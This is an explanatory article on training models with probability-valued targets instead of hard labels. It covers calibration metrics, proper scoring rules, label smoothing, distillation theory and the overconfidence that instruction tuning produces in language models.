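# Training models on degrees of confidence instead of true-or-false labels

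## Labels, probabilities and calibration

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes, such as photographs to "cat" or "dog", or claims to "true" or "false". It learns from examples that people have labelled. For each example, the program outputs a probability for every possible answer, a formula called the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the label, and the training procedure adjusts the program to reduce the loss. The label nearly always names a single answer. The alternative is to use probabilities as labels, in the hope that the trained model's outputs will reflect its confidence more accurately.

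Suppose a dataset's curator (the person or group that decides its labels, such as an expert, a crowd of annotators or a company) thinks, given the evidence, that the claim "the bridge in this town is older than the church" is about 70% likely to be true. That 70% is the curator's credence. If the dataset allows only true-or-false labels, the curator has to round the credence up and enter true = 1, false = 0, which is a hard label. A claim the curator is almost certain of gets the same label. A soft target preserves the difference by recording the bridge claim as true = 0.7, false = 0.3. Soft targets can be used with any number of classes. For a three-class task, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives [1, 0, 0] as a typical hard label and [0.8, 0.1, 0.1] as a soft one.

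### Calibration and resolution

Storing a probability of 0.7 is only worthwhile if the number means something, and calibration is the usual way to give it meaning. A source of probabilities is calibrated if 70% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 turn out true, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions and can't be seen in a single claim, such as that a bridge is older than a church, because the claim is either true or false. The most common form of miscalibration is overconfidence, in which the probabilities are more extreme than the frequencies with which the claims turn out true.

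Here are three imaginary models that each judged the same ten claims, six of which were true.

| | Claims 1–5 (four true) | Claims 6–10 (two true) | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident model | 90% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.661 |
| Calibrated model | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 |
| Base-rate model | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, groups predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and frequency, weighting each bin by its size:

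ECE = Σ (bin size / N) × |frequency in bin − average confidence in bin|

The overconfident model gave 90% confidence to five claims, of which 80% were true, a gap of 0.10. It gave 20% to the other five, of which 40% were true, a gap of 0.20. Each bin holds half the claims, so the ECE is 0.15. This result depends on the bins. If all ten claims go into one bin, the average confidence is 55% and 60% of the claims are true, so the ECE of the same predictions falls to 0.05. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

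The base-rate model has a worse problem, which its ECE does not show. It gives every claim a probability of 60%, the overall share of true claims, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone who wants to know which claims to believe. It lacks resolution, which is how well a set of probabilities separates items that differ in their true chance. Weather forecasters have long known this problem. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes a forecast that repeats the historical record for the date as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness, meaning that its probabilities stay spread out.

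The Brier score catches both faults. It is the average squared distance between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

At 90% confidence, the overconfident model has a squared error of 0.01 on each of four true claims and 0.81 on the one false claim. At 20%, its squared error is 0.64 on each of two true claims and 0.04 on each of three false ones. The total is 2.25, or 0.225 per claim, which is better than the base-rate model's 0.240, although the base-rate model has the better ECE.

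*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the score to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier and its now standard division into three parts to Allan Murphy in 1973:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and frequency, here (0.10² + 0.20²)/2 = 0.025. Resolution is the average squared distance of each group's frequency from the overall 60%, here 0.040. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240, which depends only on the ten claims, so no model can change it. The overconfident model therefore scores 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225. The base-rate model has zero miscalibration and zero resolution, so it scores 0.240.

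The trade-off between the first two parts occurs in real classifiers. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined histogram binning, which an earlier paper had recommended based only on a calibration error, and found that it improved calibration but made the classifiers less accurate. The method works on one class at a time, replacing all of a trained classifier's probabilities in a bin with the frequency found there. The earlier paper had advised against rescaling the results to sum to one. Across seven classifiers of small photographs in ten classes, average miscalibration fell from 0.063 to 0.009 while the Brier score rose from 0.781 to 1.832 (both in hundredths), and the share of wrong answers rose from 4.9% to 11%. On a harder set with a hundred classes, accuracy dropped from 77.5% to 48.3%.

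### Proper scoring rules and log loss

A scoring rule turns a reported probability and an outcome into a number. It is proper if the expected score is best when the reported probability equals the true one, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score the check takes one line. If a claim has chance q of being true and the model reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

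and only the first term depends on the report. It vanishes at p = q. With q = 0.7, a report of 70% costs 0.21 on average, 90% costs 0.25 and 100% costs 0.30.

Drop the squares and the property goes too. Under a penalty equal to the plain distance between report and outcome, a report of 70% costs 0.42 on average and a report of 100% costs 0.30, so the rule pays for exaggeration. Accuracy, the share of right answers, fails more mildly. Any report above 50% counts as "true" and earns the same, which makes accuracy proper but not strictly so in Gneiting and Raftery's terms. (Valdenegro-Toro reserves the word "proper" for the strict kind and so denies it to accuracy.)

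The other strictly proper rule that matters here is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. It punishes confident mistakes much harder than the Brier score does. A false claim at 99% costs 0.98 under Brier and 4.6 under log loss, and a false claim at 100% costs infinitely much. Most classifiers train on a general form of the same quantity, cross-entropy, which compares the model's probability p with a target t:

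cross-entropy = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

With a hard label of 1, the second term disappears, leaving log loss, which is lowest at p = 1. With t = 0.7, the whole expression is lowest at p = 0.7. The loss therefore works without modification for soft targets.

Gneiting and Raftery say that proper scoring rules encourage forecasters "to be honest", meaning to report their actual belief. Someone who believes a claim is 95% likely to be true expects the best score from reporting 95%. If the right figure is 70%, that report is honest but badly calibrated. Scoring against outcomes will eventually reveal the error. If the formula uses the curator's credence instead of the outcome, the best available score goes to whichever model agrees with the curator.

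### Two kinds of uncertainty

A credence of 70% can have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world or from ambiguity in the item itself, such as a blurred photograph. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what someone has not yet found out. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with repeated measurements of a table, where each reading is noisy no matter how many are taken. His example of epistemic uncertainty is a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which needs more examples of cats.

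Whether uncertainty counts as chance or as epistemic depends on how the situation is described. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the landing better than chance, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. Many machine-learning papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a counterexample. In it, a hidden fact leaves no trace in the training data, however large the dataset grows, but a single observation from a different source reveals it. The uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, yet more data of the same kind will never reduce it.

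A soft target of 0.7 looks the same in both cases, which is a practical problem. If 70% of competent people read an ambiguous sentence one way, 0.7 describes the sentence, and a model can do no better than to learn it. The bridge's age, however, is settled, and the 0.7 reflects what the curator hasn't read. It would be the wrong number for anyone with more information, quite possibly including a large model whose training text contained the parish records. One can still call both numbers rational degrees of belief, as *It's all in your head* (2026) does, but only the curator's number is a particular person's belief.

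### Token probabilities and stated confidence

An image classifier's probability is easy to identify, but a large language model (LLM) has at least two numbers that could count as its probability. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the first number, the probability of the whole answer. The second is the model's stated confidence, such as the 80% in "I am 80% sure". The model generates this number as tokens too, and nothing in the calculation makes it match the probability of the answer it describes. Users normally see only the stated confidence.

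A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ a good deal. On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English the two errors were about equal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models often state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong, and puts the rate above 90% for models with three to nine billion parameters.

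An answer's token probability also depends on the text that comes before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets, holding each answer and its stated confidence fixed while measuring the answer's token probability in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 model-dataset combinations when measured after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. In eight combinations, the change of context also reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE). Anyone who claims that training improved a model's calibration therefore needs to specify which probability they measured and in what context.

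### Where a graded target comes from

Training can get its degrees of confidence from five places.

- A constant. Label smoothing mixes every hard label with a uniform distribution over the K classes, so that the named answer gets 1 − ε + ε/K and each other answer ε/K. With the typical ε of 0.1 and two classes, 1 becomes 0.95. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, apply it to language models, which grow visibly overconfident when developers fine-tune them to follow instructions. The bridge and the safest claim in the dataset both get 0.95.
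- Vote shares. If seven of ten annotators say "true", the target is 0.7. The usual practice is to keep only the majority answer, and Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, object that this discards information wherever the disagreement reflects real ambiguity.
- Annotator confidence. One person can supply a whole distribution. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) describes a scheme in which each annotator names the likeliest class with its probability, the next likeliest, and a class that is out of the question. It needs fewer annotators than voting does, and it relies on their judging their own certainty well.
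- Another predictor. A larger "teacher" model or a betting market can provide the number. So can the model itself: *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* starts from how far a model's repeated answers to a question agree, and tries to train the model to state that agreement as its confidence.
- Scoring against outcomes. Here nobody writes down 0.7. The model states a probability, a later or independent check settles whether the claim was true, and a proper scoring rule supplies the reward or penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) favours training of this kind because it sidesteps the damage to calibration that comes from rewarding answers people like.

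The first four provide a number for the dataset before anyone knows the answer, but the fifth requires the answer, which for many claims never becomes known.

### Does the model learn calibration or the curator's mistakes?

Training on graded targets can make a model's reports of uncertainty better calibrated and more honest while also passing the curator's errors on to the model. Suppose a curator marks a hundred claims at 70% and 55 of them are true. A model that reproduces these targets will report 70%, which is 15 points too high. If the curator had labelled all hundred claims "true" instead, a model that reproduced those labels would report 100%, which is 45 points too high. The graded targets remove two-thirds of the error, but the remaining third looks like sensible caution, and comparing the model's reports with the curator's numbers would not reveal it.

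Honesty adds a further difficulty, because it requires a model's reports to match what it has worked out internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the internal activations of language models contain a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer is right, but that the models' stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) offers a possible explanation, arguing that such models have learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often those people are right. Training on a curator's credences could connect the stated number to the internal estimate, or it could teach models another way in which people express confidence.

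Published figures on current systems are of little help in judging their calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found dozens of benchmark results for each release but no measures of calibration.

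## What a model learns when its target is a probability

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 claims, 700 of them true, that a model cannot tell apart. They might all have the form "this bridge is older than that church", with nothing in the wording to show which are true. The model therefore has to give them all the same probability, p, and the best value is 0.70. Whether training reaches that value depends on the targets.

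### The average target

Write t₁ to t₁₀₀₀ for the targets, which can be hard labels (0 or 1) or anything in between. Since p is the same for every claim, averaging the cross-entropy over the claims leaves only the mean target, t̄:

average cross-entropy = −[t̄ log p + (1 − t̄) log(1 − p)]

The slope of this expression with respect to p is

(p − t̄) / (p(1 − p))

which is negative when p is below t̄, positive when p is above it, and zero at p = t̄. Training moves p downhill, so it pushes p towards t̄ from either side. Squared error leads to the same place:

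average of (p − tᵢ)² = (p − t̄)² + variance of the targets

The model has no influence on the variance of the targets, so the lowest value is again at p = t̄.

With more than two possible answers, t̄ becomes a list of average probabilities, one for each answer. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) proves this case by splitting the cross-entropy into the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a part that depends only on the targets. The divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are equal. More generally, in real datasets, where few claims look exactly alike, the loss is lowest when the model reports the average target given the input.

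Only the average of the targets therefore affects the probability a model learns. The model learns the same probability from a thousand targets of 0.7 as from 700 ones and 300 zeros.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose the right credence for a set of claims is 0.7, but a curator gives half of them 0.6 and the other half 0.8. The model learns the average, 0.7. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) proves more generally that adding noise with a mean of zero to the true probabilities makes training less steady but leaves the best model unchanged.

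If the curator is overconfident and writes 0.9 on all 1,000 claims, the model learns to report 0.90, and another million claims with the same error would only reinforce that number. Scored against the truth, a report of 0.90 has a worse Brier score than a report of 0.70 (0.25 against 0.21), and its log loss is worse by about 0.15 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. But scored against the curator's targets, the log loss of 0.90 is better by about 0.12 nats, so a model that started at 0.70 would improve its training loss by moving toward the less accurate 0.90.

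Errors in a curator's credences cancel only among claims that the model treats alike. If the credences are 0.2 too high in history and 0.2 too low in chemistry, the average error may be zero, but the model will learn both errors because it can easily distinguish the two subjects.

Noise in soft labels can also become bias near 0 and 1. In *Learning with Confidence*, de Vries and Thierens (2024) simulated points from two overlapping clouds and estimated the centre of each cloud, using either hard labels that named the cloud or soft labels that gave its exact probability. The exact soft labels gave better estimates at every sample size. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the soft labels and cut off any value below 0 or above 1. Beyond about 50 points, the hard labels, which had no added noise, gave better estimates. They explain that many hard labels together can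 convey the same information as a single soft label. The cut-off probably matters too, because noise can lower a probability of 0.98 much more than it can raise it, so the errors no longer average to zero.

All of this describes the point where the loss is lowest, which a real model may not reach. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) reviews evidence that models trained on another model's outputs can improve and still fail to match its probabilities. A model trained on the overconfident curator might end up at 0.87 or 0.93, but nothing in the loss pulls it towards 0.70.

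### Three kinds of hard label

Hard labels also have averages, and a label of "true = 1" can come from a fact check, a vote or one person's verdict. The table shows what a model learns about the 1,000 claims from each source, with the curator's credence for comparison. The last two columns give the penalty for reporting the learned probability instead of 0.70.

| Targets | Model learns | Extra Brier score | Extra log loss (nats) |
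|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved outcomes: 700 ones, 300 zeros | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote of nine annotators: about 901 ones | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Curator's verdict of "probably true", entered as 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 | infinite |
| Curator's credence of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Of 1,000 resolved outcomes, each the result of a later or independent check, suppose 700 are labeled 1 and 300 are labeled 0. Compared with a prediction of 0.7, the 700 labels are too high by 0.3 and the 300 are too low by 0.7, so the errors balance. *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (2022) proves that, for any number of classes, if the labels are drawn from the true probabilities, the loss is lowest when the model predicts those probabilities, even though no single label shows them.

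The majority-vote row assumes that annotators independently call each of these claims true with probability 0.7. Labels from a single annotator would then average 0.70. The majority of a panel of three says "true" with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and the majority of a panel of nine does so with probability 0.901. The model learns how often the majority says "true", which rises with the size of the panel even though the claims are the same.

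Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out this effect for logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of an answer, log(p/(1 − p)). With majority votes from m annotators, the weights grow roughly in proportion to √m, so in a large panel, quadrupling the number of annotators about doubles the log-odds. Training on each annotator's label separately keeps the weights at the right size. The proof assumes that annotators label independently, that they rely on the same underlying features, and that the distribution of those features meets certain conditions. Calibration here means matching an annotator's chance of saying "true", and under either method, the model would learn any misconception the annotators share.

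Training on majority votes harms a classifier's probabilities more than its choice between answers. Cheng and colleagues find that when a classifier is built on wrong assumptions about how people label, adding annotators keeps improving its ability to pick the likelier answer if it trains on majority votes, but eventually stops helping if it trains on all the separate labels.

In the extreme case, the curator rounds all 1,000 claims up to "true", so the model learns to give each one a probability of 1. Because 300 of the claims are false, its log loss against the correct labels is infinite. A real network never outputs exactly 1, but training keeps pushing its output closer to 1.

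A single dataset can mix these sources. Cheng and colleagues describe a collection of skin-lesion images in which biopsies confirmed the malignant cases and physicians identified the benign ones by consensus. The published labels don't record how much the physicians disagreed.

### Outcomes and overconfident networks

Language models provide some evidence that training on outcomes alone can produce calibrated probabilities, which might make soft targets unnecessary. In the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next token of existing text, and the label is the token that actually came next. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that this makes models calibrated because a miscalibrated model can easily be improved. For example, if a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it has 70% confidence, lowering its confidence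 on those questions would reduce its loss. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains, but they assume that training finds all of these improvements.

To test the idea, they sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably calibrated when they had only been through the first stage of training and answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration broke down after reinforcement learning to follow instructions, and also when a model reasoned step by step before answering. The theory predicts calibration only where a model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

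Large classifiers often become overconfident even when their labels are correct outcomes. In the 1,000-claims example, the model could not tell the claims apart, but a large network can, if only by memorising each one's wording. Each claim then forms its own group, whose average target is the claim's label, 0 or 1. The network can reduce its training loss almost to zero by giving probabilities of nearly 100% for the 700 true claims and nearly 0% for the 300 false ones. For a new claim of the same type, it has no memorised label to use and may still give an extreme probability. Morad and colleagues argue more generally that, on a finite set of hard labels, the model with the lowest loss is often one that has overfitted, meaning that it fits the training examples but fails on new ones.

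If soft targets are accurate, a network that memorises them learns the right probabilities. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves a precise version of this for a linear model with more examples than input dimensions: when the targets are the true probabilities, the same weights minimise the loss on the sample and the loss on the whole population. The network also learns the curator's mistakes, so if every target is wrongly set to 0.9, a network that memorises them will report 0.9 on new claims too.

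### How many outcomes a credence is worth

Training on a curator's credences instead of actual outcomes can reduce noise in the labels, but it can also introduce bias, because outcomes are right on average and the curator's credences may not be. Statisticians call this a trade-off between variance and bias.

If a credence is off by 0.2, its squared error is 0.04 no matter how many claims carry it. The average of n outcomes has an expected squared error of

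q(1 − q)/n = 0.21/n

where q = 0.7 is the true frequency. With five outcomes this is 0.042, slightly worse than the credence, and with six it is 0.035, slightly better. A more careful curator lasts longer. An error of 0.05 has a square of 0.0025, which the outcomes match at n = 84, and an error of 0.01 holds out until n = 2,100. In general, outcomes win once n exceeds q(1 − q) divided by the square of the curator's error.

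Here n counts only the outcomes of claims that the model treats alike. A dataset of a million claims may contain only three about medieval bridges, and for those three, a credence that is 0.2 too high is still a better guide than their three outcomes. The effective n is larger when the model can apply what it learned from similar claims. Credences therefore help most with rare types of claim and claims that nobody will ever check, but those claims also provide few outcomes for catching a curator's errors.

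Random scatter in the credences matters much less than bias. A standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01/n to the squared error, and this term shrinks as fast as the error from the outcomes. Morad and colleagues derive a similar condition for steady training. Noisy soft targets make training steadier than hard labels do, until their noise exceeds the randomness of the labels. Answers with a small true probability are the most sensitive to this noise, because its effect grows with the inverse square of that probability.

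One can also use both sources at once. A common loss adds the cross-entropy on the outcome to λ times the divergence from the soft target, where the number λ sets how much the soft target counts. Its lowest point is a weighted average:

p = (average outcome + λ × average soft target) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a model trained on outcomes averaging 0.70 and credences of 0.9 learns to predict 0.80. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) interprets the soft targets in this loss as a Bayesian prior, a belief held before seeing the outcomes. Unlike an ordinary prior, this one doesn't fade as evidence accumulates, because every new claim brings another soft target with the same weight. The model still predicts 0.80 after a million outcomes. Fang and colleagues recommend varying λ by input according to how reliable the soft target is, which requires some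 way of knowing that reliability.

### The statistical theory of distillation

The best-known formal treatment of this trade-off concerns distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the output probabilities of a "teacher" model. The same mathematics applies when a human curator supplies the probabilities, because the loss depends only on their values. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) starts from an ideal teacher that supplies the true probability of each answer given the input.

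Their first result is about the average loss on a training sample, which estimates the loss on all possible data. This estimate is right on average with either hard labels or true probabilities, but it varies less from sample to sample with true probabilities. In the 1,000-claims example, a model that reports 0.70 has a log loss of 0.36 on each true claim and 1.20 on each false one, so a small sample with too many true claims makes the model look better than it is. With targets of 0.7, the loss is 0.61 on every claim, so every sample has the same average loss.

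For an imperfect teacher, they bound the expected squared gap between the student's training loss and its true expected loss:

gap ≤ (1/N) × variance of the loss on soft targets + C × (average distance of the teacher's probabilities from the true ones)²

N is the number of training examples and C is a constant. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, while the second stays the same, as the curator's 0.04 did. So a good teacher must give probabilities close to the true ones, and picking the most likely answer correctly is not enough.

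The bound assumes that the loss has an upper limit and that the teacher and student train on separate samples. Log loss has an upper limit only if the model's outputs are kept away from 0 and 1. Menon and colleagues credit *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) with a way to reuse one sample for both teacher and student. That paper develops a related analysis, which also measures a teacher by its squared error against the true probabilities. Because the bound is only an upper limit on the gap, a student with a poor teacher may do better than it suggests.

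Menon and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with known probabilities. Training on the true probabilities made a simple classifier noticeably more accurate than training on hard labels when examples were few, and the advantage narrowed as the sample grew towards 500. They also made a teacher's probabilities more or less extreme without changing which answer was likelier, so every version of the teacher was equally accurate. The student did best with the undistorted probabilities and worse when they were distorted in either direction. Results on photographs in a hundred classes were similar. Deeper teacher networks were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their log loss and calibration error got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. Later experiments on teacher models and miscalibrated annotators measure how much of the error passes to the trained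 model.

More recently, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) reached a different conclusion about the benefit of training on probabilities. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, they prove that, for a family of models that includes logistic regression, a teacher's probabilities lead the student to the same solution as hard labels, only faster. The speed-up is largest when the labels are noisiest. They also cite 2025 experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, in which students with enough data did no better with a well-chosen teacher than with ordinary labels.

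The two results are compatible because they concern different teachers. In Xie and colleagues' finite-dataset case, the teacher has learned from the same examples as the student, so its predictions give the student no further information. Menon and colleagues consider an ideal teacher that outputs the true probabilities, which no finite sample of labels reveals exactly. A curator's credences can likewise improve the final model only if they draw on something beyond the available outcomes, such as years of experience with parish records.

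Even perfectly calibrated credences can hold a model back if it has read more about the bridges than the curator has. A larger model that could tell most of the true claims from the false ones would still learn from the curator's targets to assign 0.70 to all 1,000. Its Brier score would be 0.21, when training on outcomes could have given it a much lower score. Menon and colleagues note that a teacher's probabilities should therefore mainly reflect chance in the data, not the teacher's ignorance.

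## Label smoothing: the same doubt added to every example

Label smoothing lets a curator soften hard labels without consulting anyone. The labeled answer gets probability 1 − ε + ε/K and each other answer gets ε/K, where K is the number of possible answers and ε sets the strength of the smoothing. With five possible answers and ε = 0.1, the hard label [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] becomes [0.92, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02], however clear or doubtful the example is.

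### A penalty on large gaps

Suppose the data contain no noise, so the input always determines the answer. With hard labels, the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for the named answer approaches 1, and it never reaches a minimum. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 0.92 to the named answer and 0.02 to each of the others.

A network computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The ratio of two probabilities therefore depends only on the gap between their logits. In the five-class example the best gap is log(0.92/0.02) = 3.83, and in general it is

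best gap = log(1 + K(1 − ε)/ε)

Smoothing has the same effect as a penalty on this gap. The logarithm of each probability is its logit minus a term that all the classes share, so the cross-entropy is the shared term minus the average logit, weighted by the targets. With a hard label, that weighted average is the named answer's logit, z_y. Smoothing changes it to (1 − ε)z_y + εz̄, where z̄ is the plain average of all the logits. Hence

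smoothed loss = hard-label loss + ε × (z_y − z̄)

In the five-class example, each extra unit of gap adds 0.08 to the penalty. The hard-label loss falls at a rate of 1 − p as the gap grows, where p is the probability of the named answer. The total loss is lowest when these two rates are equal, at 1 − p = 0.08, which gives p = 0.92 again. For two classes, *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) rearranges the loss so that the penalty is symmetric and pulls the gap towards zero whichever answer has the higher probability.

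### Smoothing the 1,000 claims

In the example of 1,000 indistinguishable claims, of which 700 are true, smoothing with ε = 0.1 turns the labels 1 and 0 into 0.95 and 0.05. The model still learns the average target, which is now 0.9 times the average hard label plus 0.05.

| Hard labels | Learned without smoothing | Learned with smoothing | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved outcomes | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
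| Majority vote of nine annotators | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Curator's verdict of "probably true", entered as 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Smoothing improves the votes and the curator's verdicts, which were overconfident, but makes the outcomes slightly worse because they weren't overconfident. For the verdicts, the extra log loss falls from infinity to 0.32 nats. But smoothing moves the label in every row a tenth of the way to 50%, regardless of what is known about the bridge or church. Bringing the verdicts down to 0.70 would take ε = 0.6, and every claim that the curator had checked in the parish records would then fall to 0.70 too.

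The added doubt would be accurate only if labelling errors were equally likely on every example and favoured no particular wrong answer. With ε = 0.1, a model learns the same probabilities as it would if a random tenth of the hard labels were replaced with answers drawn at random. Some later experiments compare smoothing strengths with the vote shares of human annotators, and others smooth only the medical labels that a report left uncertain.

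Smoothing can also help when the labels are correct outcomes, because large networks memorise them. A network that memorises labels smoothed to 95% and 5% learns to output those probabilities instead of approaching 100% and 0%, so it may give less extreme probabilities to new claims.

### From accuracy to calibration

Label smoothing began as a way to make image classifiers more accurate. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues worried that hard labels keep pushing the largest logit further above the rest, which encourages overfitting and makes a network slow to adapt. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduced the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

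The effect on calibration was much larger. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that smoothing reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.150 to 0.024 on photographs in a hundred classes, from 0.071 to 0.035 on ImageNet and from 0.056 to 0.019 in English-to-German translation. Temperature scaling, a simpler method that leaves training unchanged and then divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data, did slightly better in all three cases, with errors of 0.021, 0.022 and 0.018.

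In the translation experiment, smoothing also improved translation quality but made the log loss worse. When ECE falls but a proper score gets worse, it suggests that the probabilities have become worse in some way other than calibration.

Müller and colleagues found one such loss when they used smoothed networks as teachers. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with hard labels had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. Smoothing lowered the teacher's error rate to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%. If one photograph of a poodle looks more like another breed than a second photograph does, the outputs of a network trained on hard labels can reflect that difference. Smoothing gives every wrong answer the same target, which pulls the examples of a class into a tight cluster and erases most of these differences.

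### Smoothing during instruction tuning

Huang and colleagues measured the overconfidence that language models acquire from instruction tuning, the step in which developers fine-tune them on sample instructions and answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it appeared in open models whichever dataset the developers had used. They then tuned three models themselves, with and without smoothing at ε = 0.1. These are the results on MMLU after tuning on a dataset called Tulu3:

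| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, plain | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Llama3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |

Calibration also improved on two other tests, and accuracy again barely changed. The size of the gain depended on the tuning data. With the Alpaca dataset, smoothing reduced Mistral-7B's ECE only from 0.134 to 0.094.

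Huang and colleagues use an existing theorem to explain why fine-tuning harms calibration on unfamiliar data. The theorem gives an upper bound on a model's calibration error, and that bound gets looser as the model's internal features become more redundant. Other researchers have found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse. This makes the harm plausible, but a looser upper bound does not show that the error grew.

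When Huang and colleagues tuned Llama 3 models with eight, three and one billion parameters on the same data, smoothing clearly improved the calibration of the largest but helped the other two much less. They attribute the difference to the last layer, which turns an internal vector of D numbers into one logit for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. If the layer's weights and the numbers in the internal vector are limited in size, the vector of logits has a magnitude of at most ρ√D, where ρ depends on those limits. This restricts how far one token's logit can rise above the rest.

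This puts a floor under the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The floor is on the order of

V × e^(−ρ√D)

so it rises with the size of the vocabulary and falls quickly as the internal vector gets longer. A small model with a large vocabulary has difficulty becoming overconfident in the first place. Smoothing can only reduce confidence, so it has little to correct there.

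Whether the floor matters in practice depends heavily on ρ. For a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the full theorem gives a floor of 11.7 nats if the logit vector can be at most 10 long, close to the maximum possible entropy of 12.5. If the vector can be 20 long, the floor is only 0.01 nats and has almost no effect. Gemma2-2B is also hard to fit into this account, because it has a vocabulary of that size and an internal vector of only 2,304 numbers, yet was by far the most overconfident model in the table. Huang and colleagues attribute this to soft-capping, which squeezes Gemma2's logits into a fixed range. But a cap should make extreme probabilities harder to reach, so Gemma2-2B is still evidence against this account.

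### Languages missing from the tuning data

Overconfidence from instruction tuning spreads to languages missing from the tuning data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested similar models on two sets of translated questions, one in 29 languages and one in 42. In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

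Smoothing the tuning data reduced the average ECE for every combination of model, tuning dataset and test, but by very different amounts. For Gemma2-2B on the 42-language test, tuning on the OpenHermes dataset raised the ECE from 0.051 to 0.317, and smoothing reduced it to 0.044. For Llama-3.1-8B on the 29-language test, smoothing reduced the ECE only from 0.159 to 0.153. Heavy smoothing can also lower accuracy, according to the study.

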